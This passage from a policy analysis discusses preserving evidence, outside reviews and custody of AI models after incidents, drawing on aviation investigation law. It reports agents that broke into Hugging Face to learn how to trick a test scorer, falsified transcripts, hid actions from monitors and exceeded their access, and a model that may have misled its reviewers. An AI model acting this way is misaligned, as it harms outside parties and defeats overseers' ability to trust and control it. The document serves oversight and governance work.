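Such a notice doesn't work like a court order, but it makes it very hard for a company to claim later that it didn't expect a lawsuit. This matters because in American civil litigation, a company must keep relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect to be in a lawsuit. Under the federal rules, if a party loses electronic evidence through carelessness, a court can order measures to repair the harm. If the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the court can tell the jury to assume that the lost evidence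 was unfavourable to that party. State courts have their own versions of these rules.

The notice came about two weeks after the main clean-up, too late to protect anything OpenAI had already wiped. OpenAI might have had a duty to preserve evidence before then, because it knew on July 20 that its models had probably broken into another company. But reimaging a compromised machine is a standard security measure, and a court would be unlikely to see it as an attempt to hide evidence. A company can avoid having to make that argument by copying the machine before reimaging it.

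The AI Kill Switch Act, the bill before the US House of Representatives, would require a company that received an emergency order to preserve the model's weights and "telemetry", the data that a running system reports about itself, "as soon as practicable". Naming weights is useful because a company could argue that a notice about records or documents doesn't cover them. But the clause doesn't mention the harness, the prompts or earlier checkpoints, which investigators would need for a replay.

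A bigger weakness is that the duty would begin only with the order, which might not come until the company had used its 15 days to report the incident. In July, OpenAI's responders disabled repositories and removed accounts within a day of the alert. The bill also forgives minor violations that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them, but a company could not undo the deletion of the only copy of evidence.

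Article 73(6) of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to investigate after reporting a serious incident. A provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. It only has to give notice, so it could send an email and start wiping the system a minute later. It could also argue that an emergency clean-up isn't an "investigation", which is the activity the rule restricts. That argument is doubtful because Article 73(6) treats corrective action as part of the investigation.

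Article 73 doesn't cover general-purpose models as such. Article 55 requires providers of those with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them, but has no equivalent rule against altering the model.

Sources also disagree on whether the reporting duty covers a model that a company uses only internally. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the duties begin once a model is on the market, and the model that did most of the work in July was never on the market. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the July incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI did inform the AI Office.

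The Act's text partly supports the narrower reading because it excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. The arguments against that reading are that these agents harmed an outside company and that GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale, took part. The second argument would not apply if an internal model acted alone. Developers often test their most capable models before release with safeguards switched off, so under the narrower reading no reporting duty would protect some of the most important evidence.

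Under a better rule, the duty to preserve evidence would start automatically when a developer first has good reason to suspect a serious incident. This proposal would produce many false alarms, so the duty could lapse after, say, 30 days unless an authority, a court or an affected party asked to extend it. The developer could still contain the incident, provided it first copied what it could.

### The privacy cost of keeping everything

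A preservation duty can also be too broad. In The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company in May 2025 to keep all ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. The publishers argued that people who had used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete those chats.

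The order covered consumer accounts, including paid ones, but not ChatGPT Enterprise accounts. OpenAI had to keep deleted conversations about users' health or marriages, even though those users had no part in the lawsuit. One user who tried to intervene compared the order to mass surveillance. Wang rejected the comparison because a private company was holding the data for a limited purpose in a lawsuit. OpenAI stored the chats separately and said that only a small legal and security team could access them.

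OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended in late September 2025, but it still had to hold the chats it had already saved under the order. Wang was right that storing chats is different from surveillance, but stored chats can leak, and other litigants can request them. In a separate order that November, she told OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats from an earlier period, with identifying details removed.

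A preservation order after an AI incident could usually be much narrower. In June 2026, investigators of the disputed Fable 5 jailbreak would have needed only the logs of the accounts that had tried it. An order could name the accounts, dates and types of record, and expire on a set date unless a judge renews it. But nobody knows on the first day which accounts matter, so a short, broad hold followed by a narrower one would work better than an open-ended order.

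OpenAI reports that the July incident didn't affect its customers' data, so it put few ordinary users at risk in this way. But the agents had copied private datasets and source code from Hugging Face, and some of that material may be in the files OpenAI preserved. A custodian holding stolen data as evidence should tell the owners what it has, encrypt that data separately from the other evidence, and let investigators open it only when they can't answer their question from the logs.

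## Investigators: custody of the object or access to it

What investigators can find out depends partly on who holds the evidence. After a plane crash, a public authority can take the wreckage, and the manufacturer helps on the authority's terms. After the AI incidents of 2026, the developers kept their models and largely set the terms for outside investigators.

### Who holds the wreckage after a plane crash

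The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates civil air accidents in the United States. Its main rules are in Parts 830 and 831 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations. An aircraft's operator must notify the NTSB immediately after an accident or certain serious incidents. The operator must also preserve, as far as possible, the wreckage, cargo and mail, the flight and voice recordings, and the records of the aircraft's operation, maintenance and crew. This duty to preserve starts with the accident, without a preservation notice, and lasts until the NTSB takes custody or releases the material.

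Before the NTSB takes custody, people may move or disturb the wreckage only as far as necessary to:

- remove people who are injured or trapped;
- protect the wreckage from further damage;
- protect the public from injury.

If possible, they must record its original position and condition in sketches, notes and photographs.

These exceptions would fit an AI incident fairly well. Revoking a stolen credential protects the public, and copying a disk before wiping it serves the same purpose as the photographs. The operator must also keep its internal reports and memos about the accident until the NTSB allows otherwise. For an AI developer, these would include staff messages about whether to stop a test.

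The manufacturer and the airline usually take part in the investigation as "parties". The NTSB's investigator-in-charge chooses parties from organisations whose staff, activities or products were involved and which can supply qualified technical people. A party can't send a lawyer, or anyone who represents claimants or insurers. Its representatives must give the investigator-in-charge what they learn, and they need approval before sharing it outside the investigation. However, they may tell their own organisations what they need to know to prevent another accident. Parties can propose findings at the end, but the NTSB decides what goes in the report.

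While the NTSB has custody of the wreckage, only people it authorises can have access. It releases the wreckage when it no longer needs it.

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, from the UN's civil aviation agency ICAO, sets similar standards between countries. The country where the accident happened normally investigates. It must keep the aircraft in safe custody, protected from damage, theft, decay and unauthorised access, for as long as the investigation requires. The investigator-in-charge has unrestricted control over the wreckage. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, can each send a representative, who can examine the wreckage and bring advisers, often from the manufacturer. These countries get a draft of the final report and normally have 60 days to comment. The investigating country must either amend the report or, if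 the commenting country wishes, attach the comments.

Under Annex 13, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. American law also keeps the NTSB's reports out of lawsuits for damages. These rules give manufacturers a reason to be candid, but they don't remove the conflict of interest. In a study of the NTSB published in 2000, RAND warned that the companies helping with an investigation are often the likely defendants in later lawsuits, which could compromise the investigation.

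An AI incident may also have no obvious location. The victim's servers, the developer's servers and the developer's head office could be in three countries, so an AI version of Annex 13 would need a different rule for choosing which country leads the investigation.

### The outside review of the July incident

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to review the July intrusion, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). They agreed on terms on July 29. Three researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, then spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave the team free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

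OpenAI set the review period as June 26 to July 13. Nearly all the material dated from July 7 or later, so in practice the review covered one week. OpenAI's reason for the end date was that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened on July 13. That is a sensible limit for a study of that attack, but the agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after July 13. An air accident investigator could have followed the evidence outside the review period.

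The agreement listed seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. It excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards worked and whether OpenAI had investigated properly, so the review could not explain why OpenAI failed to stop the agents.

Greenblatt recounts that the reviewers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request data. They began with about 80 transcripts of agents' activity and soon had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether these were complete, the reviewers took a random sample of messages the agents had posted and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They could trace only three of 15 messages related to Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated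 that the transcripts covered about 30 percent of the activity.

OpenAI then invited the reviewers back and gave them a much larger set of transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300 and the coverage to just over 90 percent. They learned only on this third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of some transcripts. If OpenAI had stopped after the second visit, as it was entitled to, the report would have missed this finding, which affects how far anyone can trust the evidence.

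The main findings were:

- About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.
- The internal research model accounted for about 95 percent of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5 percent.
- The agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They already had a way to produce the answers.
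- In three to six cases, an agent briefly considered alerting a human, but none did.

OpenAI had quarantined the internal model, which protected it from misuse but also prevented the reviewers from running or examining it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants such investigations to find out, among other things, whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. Either question would be hard to answer from transcripts alone.

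The three reviewers also had far too much material to read themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, do most of the analysis. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. A public authority with its own copy of the transcripts could have checked the results with another company's model.

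OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except the general scope and terms of the review. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version. It also removed some context about how the internal model was trained and used. The reviewers wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the redactions they pointed out.

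A footnote in the report is more worrying than the redactions. In it, the reviewers acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and deserve credit for disclosing the pressure, but their admission is good evidence that depending on a company's goodwill can affect what even careful investigators write. One reader, commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, wanted a neutral investigator to have "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", by law if necessary.

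### CrowdStrike and legal privilege

After a break-in, companies often hire a security firm through their lawyers, so that the firm is formally assisting the lawyers. CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its findings. If it was hired this way, its review would serve a different purpose from METR and Redwood's.

When a firm helps a company's lawyers give legal advice and prepare for lawsuits, American law may let the company withhold the firm's report and its discussions with the lawyers. The underlying facts aren't protected, so an attorney general could still demand the server logs the firm studied. But outsiders might have to repeat the analysis, and they wouldn't know whether the firm had disagreed with the company's public account.

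Hiring a firm through lawyers doesn't always keep its report confidential. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over a report on the bank's data breach by the security firm Mandiant. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for similar work, and the court concluded that the bank would have commissioned much the same report even without the prospect of a lawsuit. A company that wants a report to stay confidential therefore has a reason to keep it away from the engineers who could learn from it.

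Such an arrangement can still be useful, because CrowdStrike has expertise that OpenAI may lack and a private warning can lead to a repair. But an outside firm's check is weak public evidence when the client chose the firm and can withhold its report.

### Access since July

A second review by METR and Redwood overlapped with the first. One researcher from each organisation tested OpenAI's internal monitoring system from July 21 to August 11. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

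In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly question them without revealing the redacted information.

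UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing permanent inspectors in the largest banks. METR's daily work may well be similar, but a bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors. METR also has no access to legally privileged information, so Anthropic could withhold part of an incident investigation from it by conducting that part through lawyers.

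OpenAI announced its own pilot on November 16, with METR and three other research organisations. The access differs for each:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, examining whether models covertly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI was still negotiating the scope of a second METR assessment, of its monitoring.
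- Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and plans a longer follow-up in 2027.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Its researchers can see training data, code and intermediate checkpoints, but only for agreed models, periods and questions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). OpenAI may withhold material for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but not simply because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can interview.

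If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which is a useful safeguard. But Apollo would find it hard to confirm an employee's warning about a missing log from the logs that remain.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot but argues that it falls well short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. thezvi also quotes three recently dismissed OpenAI safety researchers who had worked closely on the July review. They thought the structure would make it easy for OpenAI to hide things.

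Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes a similar case. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the main limits the article describes come from the announcements by OpenAI and its assessors. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October.

The arrangements compare as follows:

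| Arrangement | Access | Main limit | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| July incident review | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages, nine researchers | No access to the main model | OpenAI could redact non-public information, and the reviewers could generally indicate where |
| Monitoring review, July–August | Internal code and documents, some technical staff | Escorted, on OpenAI devices kept on site | Broad summary, with no separate right to disclose redactions |
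| METR at Anthropic | Similar to the company's risk teams | No customer data, privileged information or model architecture | No veto; METR can dispute redactions publicly |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, code and training data | Agreed questions and selected staff | OpenAI can redact supporting evidence, but not because it is unfavourable |

METR's terms at Anthropic are clearly better than those of the July review, and evaluators who are already inside a company could start work within hours of an incident. But neither company has given outsiders custody of anything, so the developer would still hold the model and the logs if an incident led to a dispute.

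### What governments can demand

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the start of October. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes it as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company's models. According to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information. Unlike METR's agreement, a subpoena doesn't depend on the company's willingness, because the state can ask a court to enforce it.

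On November 16, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The state alleges that OpenAI's testing created a public nuisance and broke California's Unfair Competition Law. Bonta called the intrusion one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a court to make OpenAI give up profits from practices the state calls risky. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) adds that the state seeks monitoring systems, secure test environments and penalties of $2,500 per violation.

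These are allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published. The complaint alleges that nobody knows the full extent of the violations because OpenAI has not been transparent. The published reports don't settle that point, since METR and Redwood examined only one incident.

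None of the remedies described in these news reports would give the state custody of a model. The state could still seek to examine one through the lawsuit, because California's rules of civil procedure let each side demand to inspect, copy, test or sample the other's electronic information. Bonta could ask to test the sealed research model. OpenAI would probably object on security grounds, and a judge would have to decide.

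A lawsuit is a poor substitute for a safety investigation, though. Bonta's office is trying to win a case, and OpenAI's lawyers have good reason to provide no more than the law requires. Annex 13 separates the two kinds of inquiry because people who fear liability are less likely to explain their mistakes.

EU law gives a public body more direct access. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to supply the documentation it must keep under the Act and any other information needed to assess compliance. If that isn't enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.

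The Commission can appoint independent experts for the evaluation. It can request access through an API (the interface other software uses to access the model) or other suitable technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses risks the same maximum fine as under Article 93.

These powers would have removed several weaknesses of the July review. The Commission, not the company, would choose the experts and decide what to ask. But the Act gives it access rather than custody. Article 92 doesn't mention weights or require the provider to leave the model unaltered while experts examine it. Experts using an API would struggle to confirm that they were testing the version involved in the incident.

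Like Article 93, these powers might not cover the internal model that did most of the damage, because it was never on the market.

Apollo Research (2026) warns that without deeper access, governments may soon struggle to verify developers' claims about loss of control. Apollo sells evaluations, so it benefits if governments agree, but the July review supports its point. Even a cooperative company first supplied transcripts that covered less than a third of the relevant activity.

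### The case for an authority taking custody

The argument for custody has three premises. The first is that the developer has a conflict of interest, because it may have to pay for whatever investigators find. The July review partly supports this, since OpenAI chose the dates and edited the report. But OpenAI also supplied evidence that embarrassed it, so a conflict of interest doesn't prove that a company is hiding something. The conflict is a good reason to take decisions about scope, staff and redactions away from the developer, but an authority could make all of those decisions without moving the weights.

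Another premise is that someone could alter the evidence. An authority can detect changes to weights by recording their hash on the first day. Logs are more vulnerable because they keep growing, and because in July the agents could reach some places where records were kept. OpenAI copied the agents' message board on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the cluster that ran it. The reviewers thought it unlikely that the agents had materially altered the board but could not rule it out. An authority can't undo earlier tampering, but if it quickly takes its own copy of the logs, nobody at the company can change that copy later.

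The third premise, that a developer can withdraw access, is the most persuasive. METR and the other evaluators have access to these companies because the companies agreed to it. A law could make access compulsory, and for most investigations that would probably be enough. But if the developer deletes the only copy of a checkpoint, a right of access becomes useless and the authority can only impose a penalty. There should therefore be at least one copy that the developer can't destroy on its own.

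The main reply is that custody by an authority increases the risk of theft, because the developer would still have its own copies of the weights and thieves would have two places to attack. Developers have had serious security failures, as OpenAI did in July, and so have outside evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that an app one of its researchers had built with AI coding tools exposed a key for using public models. METR also found that some sensitive model outputs had been accessible in principle, though it believes the attackers did not see them. No one reported stolen weights, but a public agency would need much better security than this before it stored a frontier model.

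An agency's dependence on the developer's expertise is a weaker objection. The agency would need the developer's engineers to explain the model and its harness, just as the reviewers in July needed to question OpenAI's researchers. But the NTSB also relies on the manufacturer's engineers without letting the manufacturer run the investigation. The shortage of independent experts is a bigger problem. METR took part in both summer reviews and is now working at Anthropic and OpenAI, so an agency would probably have to recruit from the same small group.

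The cost of computing depends on what investigators want to do. Eleven chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each could hold a trillion-parameter model, so two or three eight-chip servers, which a government could afford, could run it for small experiments. Re-creating the July test would be far harder, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents.

These arguments favour treating records and weights differently. The authority should take copies of the logs, transcripts and internal messages after someone removes any working credentials. These records are easy to alter, and without the credentials they are much less dangerous than weights if stolen. The risk of theft is a good reason to leave the weights with the developer, as long as the developer can't change or delete them alone.

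### Supervised access to a sealed copy

The NTSB, which investigates air accidents, examines flight recorders in its own laboratory but often has engines taken apart at the manufacturer's plant, where the manufacturer's technicians do the work under NTSB supervision. The NTSB controls what happens to the engine even though it is on the manufacturer's premises.

For an AI model, the arrangement could work like this:

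1. The developer puts a copy of the weights on a disconnected drive. The authority records the hash and seals the container.
2. The developer and the authority each hold part of the encryption key, with a secure backup of each part, so neither can open the copy alone.
3. For a test, they load the copy onto a machine with no outside connection, after the authority has checked the hash.
4. The investigators choose the tests. The developer's engineers help run the machine.
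5. The investigators take the results away. The authority then watches the engineers wipe the machine, and seals the drive again.

Parts of this proposal already exist. In the monitoring review, METR and Redwood worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. Some evaluators already test models without holding the weights. For a June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) used an API to reach two versions of the model and read its unedited reasoning. However, OpenAI had to approve the published account. Investigators can also keep their tests secret from the developer. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts.

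Supervised access would have helped most with the sealed research model. OpenAI had good reason to keep it out of ordinary research, but investigators could have tested it on an isolated machine. For example, they could have given it impossible tasks in a simulated network and measured how often it broke the rules.

Developers would still reasonably worry about trade secrets. Anyone who studies a model's internal activity will learn something about its architecture, which Anthropic doesn't let even METR see. The authority could screen investigators and impose confidentiality duties, as other regulators do. It should also make the final decision on redactions, after hearing the developer's objections. Otherwise the developer could still decide what the public learns from tests it no longer controls.

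The developer's engineers could also interfere with a test, such as by changing the harness so that the model behaved better. The authority needs at least one technician of its own who can check the software and repeat a few tests without the engineers present. It also needs the legal power to require all of this, because under a voluntary arrangement the developer could refuse to open the copy once the results became damaging.

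Larger tests are harder to supervise. One person can watch two or three isolated servers in a single room, but a test with thousands of agents would need much of the developer's own cluster, with the weights loaded on many machines. Investigators should start with small tests and ask for a large one only if they can't answer the question any other way, for instance if the misbehaviour appears only when many agents work together.

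## Cloud providers and other holders of copies

An authority can safely leave a sealed model with its developer only if the developer controls every copy, and developers of commercial models often don't. Anthropic sold the use of Fable 5 both directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Amazon ran the model from accounts that Anthropic could not access. Other models have copies that are on military networks or that anyone can download, and thieves may also have copies.

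### Three cloud arrangements

A cloud company may rent computers to a developer, sell access to the developer's model, or host a model with published weights for a customer. Its powers after an incident depend on the arrangement:

| Arrangement | Who can stop the model | Who can see its activity | Who can copy or delete the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting computers to a developer | The developer, or the cloud by suspending the account or machines | The developer; the cloud sees mainly traffic and computing use | The developer; the cloud can delete stored files but may be unable to read them |
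| Selling access from accounts the cloud runs | The cloud, sometimes at the developer's request | The customer, the cloud's automated checks, and whoever reviews stored prompts | The cloud, for the copies it runs |
| Hosting open weights for a customer | The customer, or the cloud by suspending the account or machines | The customer | The customer, for its own copy; anyone can download another |

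When a developer rents computers from a cloud provider, the developer runs the model. The provider can disconnect the machines or turn them off, but it usually doesn't know which of the developer's programs is the model. According to *Data protection* in the Amazon Web Services (AWS) documentation, AWS protects the infrastructure and customers control the content they put on it.

Encryption determines whether a cloud provider can read the weights. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted in memory while a program is using it, which would make it much harder for a dishonest employee of the provider to copy a model. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked it fourth in importance among the field's priorities. The provider could still act as custodian, because it can guard and hash an encrypted file without reading it, but someone with the key would have to confirm that the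 file contains the right model.

Amazon Bedrock is the AWS service that sells access to other companies' models. After a developer delivers a model, AWS copies the developer's software into a "Model Deployment Account". AWS keeps one account per developer in each region (a group of data centres) where Bedrock operates. The Bedrock team owns and runs these accounts, and developers have no access to them. Anthropic therefore has to ask AWS to inspect or delete the copy of its model that runs on Bedrock.

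At launch, AWS offered customers Fable 5 through either Bedrock or Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates while AWS handles login and billing (AWS, 2026). Virtualization Review (2026) reports that on Microsoft's service, Foundry, requests run in Microsoft's cloud, while Anthropic processes the data and is responsible for the promised level of service. An order to stop a model "on AWS" could easily miss one of the two AWS services, so it should name each service and the company that runs it.

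Another party may hold the logs. Customers using Fable 5 on Bedrock at its launch had to agree to share their data with Anthropic, which required 30 days' retention and human review. AWS warned them that this data would leave AWS's security boundary. AWS now describes that data-sharing setting as legacy. Under a newer setting described in AWS's *Data retention*, AWS staff review the content and the developer doesn't see it. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic's September model, AWS (2026) announced a scheme that will let eligible customers keep the data in a cloud environment they control.

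These changes are good for customers' privacy, but they make evidence harder to preserve. In June, a notice to Anthropic would have covered the shared prompts. Now investigators may have to send notices to AWS or to each customer, and they need to know which setting each customer chose. If no setting requires retention, the customer may have the only transcript.

Some records can show whether a model has stopped without revealing what anyone asked it. Since October, Google's cloud customers have been able to log the model, region, length and error code of every request to a Claude model, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). If a model has stopped, these logs should show no new successful requests. But the customer must turn on logging beforehand.

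Open weights give the customer most of the control. AWS offers several ways to run DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with published weights, and none of them sends data to DeepSeek. A company's administrators can block the model on the AWS services Bedrock and SageMaker. AWS notes that these blocks don't work on versions that a customer has imported or runs directly on rented machines, so a company may still be running the model after blocking it.

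### From last resort to first responder

In a 2023 framework, O'Brien and colleagues gave cloud companies a supporting role. The developer would restrict or withdraw its model, since it controlled access. Cloud companies could help identify dangerous deployments and, as a last resort, cut off computing power. The framework also advised developers to be careful about partners with access to weights, and to reserve the right to restrict a model in their customer contracts.

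The advice about partners remains more useful than the idea of cloud providers as a last resort. On Bedrock, AWS has to carry out even a stop that the developer wants. A cloud provider is still a last resort when it rents machines to a developer that refuses to act.

There is still little guidance for joint responses. *AI Security Priorities* ranks incident playbooks tailored to AI supply chains third for cost-effectiveness, but describes them as something the field has yet to develop. A useful playbook would list every service that runs the model and a contact at each who can stop the model, even at night.

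Cloud providers' contracts give them broad powers to suspend customers. AWS's standard customer agreement has long let it suspend an account immediately, on notice, if the customer's use creates a security risk, could harm other customers or may be illegal. AWS has also promised not to delete a departing customer's content for 30 days, unless AWS closed the account for cause. Evidence of an incident would therefore have the least protection when AWS had the most reason to close the account. A large developer probably negotiates its own terms, and it should ask for a preservation period that applies however the contract ends.

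Notice periods in these contracts mostly concern commercial changes. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page lists June 9, 2027 as the earliest date for retiring the model, with a legacy period of at least six months. Customers lost Fable 5 three days after launch because of a government order, which a commitment about planned retirement doesn't protect against.

Under the US Stored Communications Act, a government body can require a cloud provider to preserve records and other evidence in its possession for 90 days, and can renew the request for another 90. It doesn't need a judge's approval to make the request. This could protect logs well, though it isn't clear whether model weights count as evidence under the Act. A request doesn't stop the model from running. The provider may also comply by making a copy, which the custodian would have to add to the quarantine inventory.

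### How the clouds suspended Fable 5

AWS posted a notice at 01:26 UTC on June 13, about four hours after the written directive reached Anthropic. According to the copy in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), Anthropic had asked AWS to revoke access to both models "for all users in all regions". The request fits Bedrock's design, because only AWS can enter the accounts that run the model. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm in Washington, half an hour after the notice, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

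Other sellers acted separately. On June 12, GitHub suspended Fable 5 in all versions of Copilot, its coding assistant, and left the other Claude models available (GitHub, 2026). GitLab, a rival service, kept offering Fable 5 in its chat tool after the model had stopped working. Users got errors until engineers removed it, according to the incident record in GitLab's *Duo* (2026). The harm was modest because users could switch to another model by hand, but an unattended automated process might have failed.

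Google Cloud's release notes record that Fable 5 became available on June 9 but have no entry for its withdrawal. Google may have told customers in some other way. A custodian would need a dated confirmation from every seller, because one platform's public notice is not evidence that the others have stopped offering the model.

None of the notices mentioned deleting or sealing copies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found the model working again on Bedrock on July 1. Vercel, which resells access to many models, restored it the same day. Zheng's *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* (2026) describes it as the same model with updated safety filters. The quick return suggests that AWS kept its copies throughout, though Anthropic could also have delivered the model again, and either would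 be consistent with a pause.

### Amazon as investor, seller and accuser

Amazon had several interests in the models it was switching off. It had invested about $13 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic had committed to spend $100 billion on AWS, according to the Miami Herald. Amazon also sold access to Fable 5, and its researchers had written the report that preceded the directive.

Amazon shared the findings with Anthropic first, according to The Irish Times. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned them to White House officials on a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, according to two sources cited by Fortune (2026). Jassy told Bessent that the cyber capabilities of every lab's frontier models worried him. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning,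 according to Axios, so Amazon's report may not have been the only cause of the directive.

Amazon would not discuss the calls but said that governments often seek its advice on security risks. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that officials would not have intervened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and either fixed the problem or paused access. On that account, Amazon had found a real risk and Anthropic had dismissed it. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents.

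Amazon's roles as investor, supplier and competitor all affect whether it would be a suitable custodian. As an investor and supplier, it loses money if Anthropic loses customers, so it has a reason to want an early restart. Its warning is somewhat more credible because it put that investment at risk. But Amazon also sells its own AI models, and a company that competes with a model's developer shouldn't decide how long that model stays offline.

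Amazon is equipped to be a custodian because it already sells access to the model. It has the copies, the machines and staff who know how to stop the service. It also earns money when the model runs, so an outsider should be able to check that the model has stopped. The chained logs described earlier would help, as long as Amazon regularly sent the latest hash to someone outside the company.

Amazon's part in the accusation is the most serious problem. Anyone testing its claim would need the researchers' prompts, the model's answers and its exact version. If Amazon had the only copy of those records, it could leave out failed attempts. Air accident investigators let a manufacturer help but don't let it control the wreckage. An accuser should likewise hand over its records so that it isn't the only one holding the evidence.

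Amazon could reasonably stop a model and store a sealed copy, provided it couldn't open the copy alone. It should have no vote on whether the accusation was right or when the model returns. The same applies to Google, which sells cloud services and also develops rival models.

### Copies beyond the developer's reach

After the directive, US officials and company executives said the Pentagon and other agencies were still using Anthropic's most advanced models, according to The Irish Times. Anthropic, however, had said it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users. The officials may have meant an earlier model such as Mythos Preview, or copies that didn't depend on Anthropic's service. The directive restricted only foreign nationals, so it didn't prevent American officials from using the models.

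In its dispute with the Pentagon over the supply-chain label, Anthropic told the court that it could not shut off or alter Claude once the military was running it on a closed government system. Anthropic had a reason to stress this, because the government had raised the concern that the company might interfere with military operations. But the claim is plausible, since a developer can't send commands to a network it has no connection to.

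Only the agency or its contractor could stop a copy on a government network after an incident. The developer may not know how many backups exist, and its investigators may not have clearance to ask. A developer that announces a quarantine should at least say that it excludes copies on government networks. The agency could then appoint its own custodian and give an inventory of those copies to an inspector with clearance.

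Government use doesn't always put a model out of reach. That depends mainly on whether the network is isolated and who operates it. AWS, for example, now offers Fable 5.1 in GovCloud, its separate regions for sensitive US government work. Anthropic's rules on data retention, safety review and access apply to that model wherever it is offered.

Open weights are harder to control because no list of holders exists. If a government ordered AWS to stop hosting DeepSeek-R1, AWS could quickly remove the versions in its own catalogues. But it would have to search customers' rented machines to find the copies they run there, and many customers encrypt their files. A customer who lost access could also download the weights again and run them elsewhere. The order would therefore make the model less convenient to use without giving the government custody of it.

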